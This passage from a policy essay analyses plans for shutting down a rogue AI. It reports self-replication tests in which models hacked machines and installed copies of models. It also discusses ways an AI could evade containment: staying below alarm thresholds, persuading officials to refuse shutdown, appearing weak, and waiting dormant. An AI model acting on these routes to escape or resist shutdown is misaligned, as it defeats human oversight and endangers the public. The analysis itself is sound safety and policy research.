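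Containment also does little good if a few copies can cause irreversible harm before anyone stops them. In the plague example, one copy with money and an email account might be enough. So the case for planning gains from the distinction between eradication and containment only if the system needs many copies, or a lot of time, to do great damage.

### Tests of self-replication

METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in November 2024. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. They add that until recently even the leading models couldn't complete every step of self-replication. Researchers have since measured how close models come to this.

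In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain resources, get a model's weights out of its developer's systems, install a copy elsewhere, and keep it running. They found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at that time, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues report that success in the UK AI Security Institute's own self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute saw no case of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

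RepliBench tested the components separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested them together. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into another, deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working AI model there. They excluded runs in which the model refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the remaining runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

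*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The Claude and GPT models did not meet that definition because they had no access to their own weights. They instead installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Three Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs. In another trial, a small Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

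Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 estimate that Air and colleagues cite. This gives some support to the critics' point about speed. But in the trial across four countries, each copy attacked just one more machine, so the number of copies grew by one at a time rather than doubling. The researchers also provided the targets, which had suitable hardware, one easy flaw each and none of the usual defenses. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable. The results show that copying is quick once a suitable machine is available, but not how often a rogue AI would find one. Nor do they show whether a model would try to replicate on its own, since the researchers told the models to do so.

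*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is more cautious. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the models that did best in the Palisade tests and the stronger ones developers have released since.

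Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may have no responsible way to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. Governments might then have to rely on laboratory tests and incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to estimate how fast a rogue AI would spread. Meanwhile, Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer counts self-replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

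### Scarce hardware

The most common technical reply to the copying argument is that large models need hardware that is scarce and fairly easy to locate. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-center GPUs, the specialized chips that run most AI models. Air and colleagues expect the most capable systems to need substantially more hardware, and perhaps specialized infrastructure. Such a system could either run at full strength in a limited number of data centers, which governments could identify and disconnect, or spread more widely in a weaker form.

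As long as this trade-off lasts, a playbook that covered the large data centers would cover most of the places where the strongest systems could run. In the AFP report, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, says an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice for a centralized system that its operator fully controls, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other machines and software.

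The trade-off is weakening, however. The Qwen model that succeeded in 33% of runs needs only one data-center GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. A capable rogue AI might also be able to train a smaller model to do much of its work. Hardware limits a dormant AI much less than a growing one, because stored weights need only disk space. Gruetzemacher concedes that a system restarted from fragments on consumer devices might run extremely slowly. This would give defenders more time if they noticed the system.

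### A plan that the AI has read

Developers train AI models on vast amounts of public text, so a capable system would probably know any published plan. Governments could keep the details secret, but many officials in several countries would have to know them and practise using them. Secrecy would also offer limited protection, because governments have only a few kinds of measures available. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. A capable AI could infer that governments would target some of these. It seems safest to assume, as the critics do, that the AI knows the plan.

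Some containment measures work even if the AI knows about them. An AI that knows which level of activity triggers an alarm can try to stay below it. But if operators can cut the power to a building, the computers inside will stop whether or not the AI expected it. Advance knowledge helps the AI only if it can leave the building first or interfere with the controls or the operators. Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except the key. A good playbook would rely mainly on measures that meet this standard and treat secret triggers as a bonus.

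Researchers at RAND have tried to find safeguards of this sort. Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 report by Geist and Moon that looked for fundamental limits on what any artificial general intelligence could do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater built on it in a RAND report the same year. Their summary of that report, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, proposes basing defenses on the limits of computation, information theory and physical action, which would bind even a superintelligence. They present this as a hypothesis to test and accept that perfect containment may never exist.

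They illustrate the approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to send a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. In each round they assume a more capable AIvan, from one that finds stored keys to one that discovers new physics. The defenders respond by moving the keys offline, shielding the equipment against stray signals, and adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which combines the message *m* with a random key *k* of the same length to give the coded text *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*. If the key is truly random, secret and never reused, then P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*), meaning that the coded text contains no information about the message except its length, so even a more intelligent AIvan could learn nothing else from it.

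A one-time pad would be useful to governments that had to coordinate a shutdown while a rogue AI was monitoring their communications. But it protects messages only in transit. It doesn't protect against an AI that has already compromised the recipient's computer, and it doesn't remove any copies of the AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that layered defenses in general make an attack take more time and resources and increase the chance that somebody notices it. That would help most in the first hours after an escape.

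Critics of this approach doubt that anyone could harden the world's infrastructure against a superintelligence. They point out that human attackers have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, which became public in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Security reviews take years, while an AI might become superhuman much faster. Defenders would also have to protect weapons, water supplies, cars, power plants and everything else an AI could turn against people, and a superintelligence might invent a weapon that no existing defense covers.

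The critics seem right about superintelligence. Physical limits make some things impossible for any AI, but people may still build systems that an AI can defeat without breaking those limits. The rejoinder is weaker when the goal is only to make a playbook work, because governments then mainly need to protect their own communications and the means of shutting down large data centers. This is still difficult, but far easier than protecting everything a rogue AI might attack.

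### Persuasion and divided authority

Vermeer and Heitzenrater also argue that an AI could not count on persuading people and would risk discovery by trying. They suggest requiring several people to approve any sensitive action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one official. If three officials must all approve its release and decide independently, its chance of success is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Independence is doubtful here as well, since an argument that convinces one official may convince the others, but requiring more approvals still makes release less likely.

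Hinton worries about the opposite decision, where the AI wants people to refuse a shutdown. If all three officials must approve the shutdown, the AI needs to persuade only one to refuse, and its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. A rule that protects against wrongful release could therefore make a shutdown much easier to block. An international plan that required unanimous consent would have this problem on a larger scale.

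A playbook could reduce the problem by letting a few people start containment but requiring many to agree to end it, though this would lead to more false alarms. Pre-authorization would also help, because officials would have made the main decision before the AI had any reason to influence them. But somebody would have to be able to cancel a mistaken shutdown, and an AI could try to persuade that person. No voting rule would be enough against a system that could reliably persuade almost anyone.

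### AI systems on the defenders' side

Another reply is that defenders will have AI too. If AI thinks much faster than people, defenders could use it to search logs, recognize copies and recommend measures just as quickly. This could remove much of the rogue system's advantage in detection and verification. It would help less with authorization, unless governments let AI systems order shutdowns themselves, which would further reduce human control.

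The reply also depends on having AI defenders that are trustworthy and roughly as capable as the rogue AI. The most capable defender might be another copy of the rogue model, with the same unintended goals. An older or simpler model would be easier to trust but more likely to lose. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI built to hunt a rogue AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, and Vermeer considers such tools speculative. AI defenders therefore help most against weaker rogue AIs, when developers have a more capable model in reserve.

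### For which systems the objection succeeds

The objection mostly fails against a system that resists shutdown but can't spread well. Such a system may think faster than its operators, but it has no other computers to move to, so shutting off the ones it runs on would stop it.

The objection probably holds against any plan that promises to eradicate a swarm of simple agents, because some copies would survive on machines that nobody thought to check. But it doesn't show that containment would fail. Ordinary computer worms have survived for years on neglected machines after security companies learned to block them, and a weak rogue AI might become a similar nuisance, costly and permanent but manageable.

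When a highly capable system has only just escaped, the outcome depends mainly on how quickly governments act. If it still runs in a few data centers, a measure that takes effect within hours could stop it, but a plan that starts with three days of consultation would probably be useless. The objection therefore holds against slow plans, but a pre-authorized one might still work. It is hard to say how likely that is, because nobody has measured how fast such a system would find new machines in the real world.

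The objection holds for a superintelligence, and probably also for a somewhat weaker system that has had months to establish itself. An AI that can persuade officials, prepare for every likely measure and do irreversible harm with a few copies of itself would defeat any plan proposed so far. Physical limits and defensive AI systems might delay it, but only prevention offers much protection.

Officials would often not know which of these systems they were facing. A highly capable AI could have good reason to appear weak at first, and the hours in which a plan could have worked might be over before its behavior showed how capable it was. Governments would have to act on early, ambiguous evidence, and they would close some data centers that turned out to be harmless.

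## The objection that governments would not shut down their own data centers

Critics can accept that a fast joint shutdown would contain many rogue AIs and still expect governments to refuse to do their part.

Machines that run a copy of a rogue AI may also run payments, hospital software or government services, and leaders who switch them off will have to answer to everyone who loses those services. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect shutdowns to do more harm as companies and armed forces hand more work to AI. People will lose the skills to take that work back, until switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Within a few years, shutdowns might become too disruptive for governments to accept.

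Leaders also have to consider rivals that keep their data centers running. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. By comparison, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium on AI development for similar reasons. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the moratorium, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

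An emergency shutdown would require less of governments than a moratorium. It might last only days, which would limit what a rival could gain, and the danger would already have appeared. But dormant copies of the AI could make the shutdown last much longer. And if the rival had raised the alarm, its request to shut down could look like attempted sabotage.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The suspicion of sabotage is reasonable, because some strategists openly recommend it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that the great powers are already in a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through a vastly more powerful AI, they say, its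 rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because they would be threatened whether that state controlled the AI or lost control of it. They argue that the expectation of sabotage would deter any state from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spying on the developer's staff and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
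3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Steps 2 to 4 closely resemble what a state would do to contain a rogue AI in another country, which is a problem for a containment playbook. In both cases, the state would try to cut the power, cooling or network, or disable the chips. Suppose an American data center used for military research loses its cooling one night. A pump may have broken, China may have attacked the project, or China may have been trying to stop a rogue AI that was spreading from the building. Even if China publicly said it was stopping a rogue AI, the United States would have reason to doubt it, because a state that wanted to set back American research would say the same thing.

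Covert sabotage can worsen distrust between governments. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, and they note that the unpredictability of training runs would provide cover. Such attacks may well be less likely than missiles to start a war. But if states came to expect them, they would suspect sabotage whenever a data center had an unexplained fault, and they would find it harder to believe one another during a real emergency.

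A government might also distrust a rival's request to shut down its data centers. If it thinks the rival is as likely to invent an alarm as to pass on a true one, it would give an alarm from that rival only a 50% chance of being real. The government would need its own evidence, and establishing who was responsible could take up much of the time available.

As remedies, the strategy proposes that states agree on what each step of the ladder means, build large data centers away from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals can tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. It also mentions "joint off-switches", without explaining who would control them. These ideas could be useful in a containment playbook, but MAIM is mainly a way to stop a project before the AI becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues write that once one powerful system is loose, "there may be no wrestling back control".

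### A game between two states

A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows when the objection holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two states loses 10 if a rogue AI is not contained, and that a state loses 3 by shutting down its own data centers. In the all-or-nothing version, containment works only if both states shut down. In the partial version, each shutdown reduces each state's loss from the AI by 2, whatever the other state does.

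| What the states do | Losses of A and B, all-or-nothing | Losses of A and B, partial |
|---|---|---|
| Both shut down | 3 and 3 | 9 and 9 |
| Only A shuts down | 13 and 10 | 11 and 8 |
| Only B shuts down | 10 and 13 | 8 and 11 |
| Neither shuts down | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

In the all-or-nothing version, a state that expects the other to shut down should do the same, because it then loses 3 instead of 10. A state that expects the other to refuse should refuse too, because shutting down alone would raise its loss to 13. There are two stable outcomes, one where both shut down and one where both refuse, meaning that neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. Both states would prefer the first, but they may end up in the second only because each doubts that the other will shut down.

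Let *p* be the probability that the other state shuts down. A state that shuts down expects to lose 3*p* + 13(1 − *p*) = 13 − 10*p*, while a state that refuses loses 10. So a state should shut down if *p* is above 0.3. That threshold is fairly low, and two governments that had rehearsed a plan together might well be confident enough in each other to meet it.

A state needs a higher *p* to justify shutting down when the alarm may be false. If *g* is the probability that the alarm is real, the expected loss is 10*g* from refusing and 3 + 10*g*(1 − *p*) from shutting down, so a state should shut down only if *p* is above 0.3/*g*. For an alarm from a distrusted rival, where *g* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6. If *g* is below 0.3, no amount of trust is enough, because even a successful joint shutdown would cause a larger loss than the expected loss it prevented.

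The two states may also have different evidence. Suppose the state where the AI escaped has the developer's logs and is 90% sure that the alarm is real. It needs *p* to be above 0.33. The other state has seen only a summary and is 40% sure, so it needs *p* to be above 0.75. The first state may realize this, conclude that the second is unlikely to act, and refuse to act itself despite its strong evidence.

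The model so far leaves out what a rival gains by staying open. Suppose when only one state shuts down, the other gains 2 at its expense, perhaps by taking its customers. The threshold for a certain alarm then rises from 0.3 to 0.5. For an alarm with an even chance of being real, it rises to 1, so a state would gain nothing by shutting down even if it were certain the other would. Together, modest doubts about the evidence and modest rivalry are enough to prevent a shutdown that would benefit both states.

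A coordinated shutdown is also harder when more states are involved. If an AI runs in three countries and all three must act, each government needs at least a 30% chance that both of the others will. If those two decide independently, each has to be about 55% likely to act. With ten other countries, each has to be about 89% likely. In practice governments watch one another, so a few early shutdowns or refusals could lead the rest to do the same.

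The prospects for cooperation are much worse in the partial version, because a state that shuts down gives up 3 to reduce its own loss by only 2. Refusing therefore always leaves it 1 better off, even though both states would be better off if both shut down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Greater trust doesn't help, because a state certain that the other will shut down still does better by refusing.

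Which version is more realistic probably depends on the AI. The all-or-nothing version roughly fits an AI that could start again or do irreversible harm from one surviving copy, because a shutdown in one country would achieve little unless the others joined in. The partial version better fits a swarm of simple agents whose damage is roughly proportional to the number of machines they occupy. Governments might therefore find it easier to cooperate against the AI they fear most, but a shutdown is also least likely to stop that AI.

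### How the replies change the game

The usual reply is that the danger is shared. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a state which loses control of its AI endangers all the others. If each state would lose 30 rather than 10 to an uncontained AI, the all-or-nothing threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1. In the partial version, a bigger danger helps only if each shutdown then prevents more harm. If each shutdown removes a fifth of the loss, a state does better by acting once the loss is above 15, because a fifth of 15 equals the 3 it loses by shutting down. But leaders will act on their own estimate of the danger during the crisis. The government of the country where the AI was built may rate the danger lower than its neighbors do, because it trusts its own engineers to regain control.

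Proponents also point out that under most plans each state would act only on its own soil. No foreign agency would touch its data centers, so it wouldn't have to treat the measure as an attack. This reduces the political part of the assumed loss of 3 from a shutdown. If the total fell to 2, the all-or-nothing threshold would fall to 0.2, and in the partial version a state would have no net loss from acting. However, the state would still lose payments and hospital systems as before, and its government might still suspect the motives of whoever asked it to act.

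Automatic triggers would raise *p*. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, that every data-center chip should need a message from the authorities each minute and stop if the message doesn't come. If both states used such chips and the same trigger stopped the messages in both, *p* would be close to 1, and no leader would need the courage to act during the crisis.

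The states would then bear the losses from every false alarm. With the numbers used here, a joint automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if more than 30% of the alarms that trigger it are real. The commitment could also fail to bind a government that can secretly keep sending messages to its own chips, because that government still has the choice. In the partial version, it would have a reason to send them.

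Verification can change both *g* and *p*. Shared logs help a government judge whether the alarm is real, and inspections help it judge whether the other state has shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras in data centers and satellite searches for undeclared ones. They also suggest AI inspectors that could examine code on site and report only whether the facility complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They propose these tools mostly for tracking chips and checking what a rival is building. Confirming a shutdown should be easier, at least at large sites, which normally use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

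If states can check each other quickly, they can shut down in stages. Suppose they do it in five equal steps, and each stops if the other fails to take the first. A state then risks only 0.6 at the start instead of 3, and it needs an 8% chance that the other will complete all five. The delay might be acceptable against a slow swarm, but it would waste the first hours after a capable system escaped.

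Governments can use incident channels to share evidence, which affects *g*, and to make promises, which affect *p*. In the all-or-nothing version, a promise to shut down is fairly believable because a state that intends to refuse gains nothing by persuading the other to act. Such a state does gain something in the partial version, or whenever it can take business from a rival that has shut down, so its promises are less believable in those cases. The US-China alert channel could be used to share evidence, but neither government has said publicly that the channel would be used for commitments to act.

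The most direct way to change the partial version would be to penalize refusal, since any penalty above 1 would make shutting down the better choice. Trade sanctions might be enough. MAIM could also serve as a penalty, because a state that refused would have to expect sabotage. But an attack to enforce a shutdown could lead to a much larger conflict, particularly between nuclear powers, and governments might reasonably doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

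### Health and nuclear precedents

Governments have already made binding promises about emergencies that cross borders. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international health emergency. If the WHO asks about a reported outbreak, a country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Countries may restrict travel more than the WHO recommends, but they must justify serious restrictions on health grounds and report them within 48 hours. The regulations include no penalties for countries that break these rules.

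Compliance during the Covid-19 pandemic was poor at several points. The WHO asked China about the cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. On 30 January it declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time, and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. Many countries restricted travel anyway, and many of those didn't report it as the rules required. The declaration was an agreed trigger for action, but most of the states that had accepted it did little to prepare at home and waited to see what would happen. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode for the WHO's members, called February 2020 a lost month.

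States also punished South Africa for being honest about a new COVID-19 variant. In November 2021, its scientists quickly reported what became known as Omicron, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that detects a rogue AI on its territory could expect similar treatment, such as other countries blocking its networks or no longer using its AI companies. The two-state model leaves out this reason not to raise the alarm. A playbook could weaken it by promising help to the first country to report, although South Africa's experience suggests that frightened governments might ignore such a promise.

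The pandemic is also evidence against the objection. By early April 2020, governments had asked or ordered about half of humanity to stay at home, at enormous economic cost and without a treaty obliging them to or assurances that their rivals would do the same. A lockdown protected a country's own hospitals even if its neighbors stayed open, so in the model's terms it reduced the country's own loss by more than it cost. Governments would probably shut down data centers too if they expected such a benefit at home, but the record suggests they are less reliable when most of the benefit goes to others.

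After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing to the outside world until 28 April, when a Swedish power station had already detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected about any accident that could send significant radiation across a border. Governments can evidently negotiate quickly after a disaster, but this treaty requires only a warning, which is a far smaller burden than a shutdown.

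A government may not even warn other countries. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to be harmful there. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country ever notified the others of one, so Europe had to rely on its own instruments. No comparable network can detect a rogue AI in another country's data centers, so a state that kept quiet would have a better chance of keeping the problem secret.

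Germany's response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011 is closer to a shutdown. Within days, the government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline, while neighboring France kept its own running. No treaty required this, and it gave an advantage to competitors of Germany's electricity companies. But the public was badly frightened, and an important state election was less than two weeks away. Frightened voters might also push a government to close data centers, but probably late, since they are unlikely to fear a rogue AI during the hours when containment is easiest.

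### The British kill-switch debate

In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States debated whether governments should have the power to shut down AI within their own borders. An international plan would depend on such powers, because a government can hardly promise another that it will close a data center if it has no legal authority to do so.

In Britain the debate centered on Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would allow ministers to create "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center or AI systems in it. To use them, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would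 report to Parliament within seven days. Data centers would have to install the necessary equipment, keep secure communication channels and hold regular drills. If officials stepped in because an operator had broken the rules, the High Court could cancel their measures or order compensation.

This is close to what the domestic part of a containment playbook would need, and the drills and equipment would give other countries some reason to believe that Britain could act. However, the wording covers only AI systems that somebody has made available to many people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. Read literally, it might not cover an escaped agent running unnoticed on rented British servers.

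Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven other MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, supported the amendment, as did the campaign group Control AI. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil. Miotti therefore treats the ability to shut down data centers as part of sovereignty, whereas critics of international plans expect governments to refuse shutdowns in order to protect their sovereignty. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that members of the House of Lords also wanted emergency powers, and that others thought Britain would still need to rely less on foreign technology.

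The UK government refused Sobel's request for an emergency power over particular data centers and systems. On 11 September the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. This is true of AI in general, since much of the AI that people use in Britain runs abroad, but it is a weaker answer to Sobel's narrower request.

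Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, nevertheless found the refusal understandable. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* reports his view that a switch for a single country would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the whole infrastructure took part. In the all-or-nothing version of the game, this is a good reason for Britain not to use a switch alone, but a much weaker reason not to have one. Preparing a switch would cost far less than using it, and other states would be more willing to act if they knew that Britain could.

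British ministers can already make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and these might allow a shutdown in a crisis. But the Act wouldn't ensure that operators had installed the equipment and practised beforehand, and without those preparations a shutdown would probably take days rather than minutes.

In October the government added its own AI amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help officials understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026) criticizes the change in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and says that officials could inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and penalize those that refused. Such a power could improve verification, because officials might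 see evidence held by a foreign developer, but it would do little to stop an AI that was already spreading.

Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A country in this position may worry that companies will respond to tough emergency powers by offering it less, which would discourage it from preparing for a shutdown as well as from carrying one out.

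By the end of November the government's tone had changed. In the Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on this under Britain's presidency in 2027. The announcement mentions no power to shut down data centers. The government therefore wants other countries to agree on a principle that it has so far declined to put into British law, at least in the form Sobel proposed.

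### The American bills and the operators' incentives

The United States had two separate kill-switch proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. Hall reports that it would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products, and that it was still in committee in mid-September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the Senate blocked the other bill, Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September.

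Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can stop, and Rand Paul objected, so the bill did not come to a vote. Paul argued that Congress should first understand the technology better, and that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected because it would cause further delay. A day before the objection, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills before Congress to advance.

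So the episode is little evidence of how many senators would support a kill switch, but it shows how easily a rule that requires everyone's consent can stop a measure, even within one legislature and without an emergency. Paul's objection is also relevant to a playbook, because governments that want to pre-authorize a shutdown have to say which systems it covers. A broad definition would raise the cost of the shutdown and lose support, while a narrow one might miss the rogue AI.

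Kennedy's bill would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. This may make it more acceptable to people who distrust the government, but Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall that operators have little incentive to shut down. Although Vermeer considers a local cut-off technically trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", using it would hurt a company's operations and competitive position.

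Most of the harm from a rogue AI would fall on people other than the company that runs the servers. In the same model, a company that would bear only a tenth of a loss of 10 would weigh a loss of 1 against a shutdown cost of 3, and it would refuse even if its shutdown were certain to contain the AI. Its managers would also have to decide before they had all the information, as Nitzberg points out, and they might expect more blame for a needless outage than for waiting another hour.

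This may be too pessimistic about the largest developers, which could lose their reputation or their right to operate if their own model caused a disaster. It applies better to a cloud provider that hosts a copy of somebody else's model. Governments could give operators more reason to shut down by making them liable for the harm, or by compensating them for shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond, and that without the right policies "they have no prayer". Written rules would at least protect an engineer who shut systems down and turned out to be wrong.

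Some people in the industry want the government to require kill switches. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, floated the idea in September. A company that would never shut down alone could sensibly support such a rule, because it would lose fewer customers if its competitors had to shut down too. But the rule would also have to cover when companies must use the switch. If a government required only the equipment, it could promise its partners that its companies were able to shut down, but not that any of them would.

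## The objection that plans create false assurance and weaken prevention

A containment playbook could do harm even if nobody ever used it, because it might change what people do before an AI escapes. Critics worry about at least three changes. Leaders might take bigger risks because they believe a remedy exists. Money, talent and political attention might move from preventing an escape to responding to one. Institutions might use the plan to appear prepared when they aren't. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a government could waste money on a useless plan without becoming more reckless, or become more reckless because it has a good one.

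### When a plan does net harm

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *P* without a plan. The plan averts a fraction *q* of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen (earlier, *q* meant the chance of an escape), but it also makes people less careful, which raises the probability by a fraction *d*. With the plan, the probability is *P*(1 + *d*)(1 − *q*), so the plan does net harm when *d* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*).

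A plan that averts 20% of catastrophes breaks even if false assurance increases the number of potential catastrophes by 25% (0.20 ÷ 0.80). Developers would have to become much more careless to cause a rise that large. A plan that averts 5% breaks even at a rise of only about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95), which one large developer might cause by cutting short its safety testing.

This objection applies most to weak plans because they can reassure people as much as strong ones do. People respond to how well they think a plan works, and few politicians could tell a plan that averts 5% of catastrophes from one that averts 20%. Suppose a company accepts a fixed level of risk and believes that a plan averts 20% of catastrophes. It would feel free to take 25% more risk. If the plan does avert 20%, the total risk is unchanged, and the company has used the whole benefit to develop faster. If the plan averts only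 5%, the probability of a catastrophe rises by about 19%, because 1.25 × 0.95 ≈ 1.19. Even if the company took only 5% more risk, the weaker plan would do almost no good.

The formula leaves out false alarms and any gains from faster development. It also assumes that *q* stays the same, which is doubtful. A reassured developer might build more capable systems, which are harder to contain. If *q* fell from 20% to 10% as a result, an 11% rise would cancel the benefit.

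### Risk compensation in other fields

Risk compensation means taking more risks in response to a safety measure. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 by arguing that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously. A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s found that cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as cabs without them, apparently because the drivers with anti-lock brakes had become more aggressive.

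Other studies found much smaller effects, or none. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that American seat-belt laws saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that the laws made drivers more dangerous to others. A 2019 review of 23 studies on bicycle helmets found little or no evidence that helmets make cyclists reckless. People probably do compensate sometimes, but seldom by enough to cancel out the benefit of a measure that works well.

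But drivers and cyclists risk their own lives, whereas most of the harm from a rogue AI would fall on people outside the company that built it. Banking may be a better comparison. With deposit insurance, a government promises to repay customers if their bank fails, so the bank can take risks without scaring them away. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, particularly where institutions were weak.

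Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, raises the same worry as a containment playbook, because having a remedy for global warming might weaken efforts to prevent it. But in an experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016, Germans who had learned about the technique bought no fewer carbon offsets than those who hadn't. This result is mildly reassuring, although governments may behave differently from individuals spending small sums.

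James Hedlund's 2000 review of the research suggests that people take more risk in response to a safety measure mainly when they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk, and they are free to do so. AI developers would certainly notice an international playbook. Competition gives them a reason to move faster, and few rules restrain them.

It is less clear that a playbook would make developers feel protected. Deposit insurance helps a bank keep its customers, but a plan for governments to cut off the responsible company's data centers would threaten that company's business and might make it more careful. Governments would weaken this effect if they compensated operators for shutdowns to make the operators more willing to act. Politicians face no such penalty for trusting a bad plan, so false assurance is probably a greater danger among governments than among developers.

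### Money, talent and political attention

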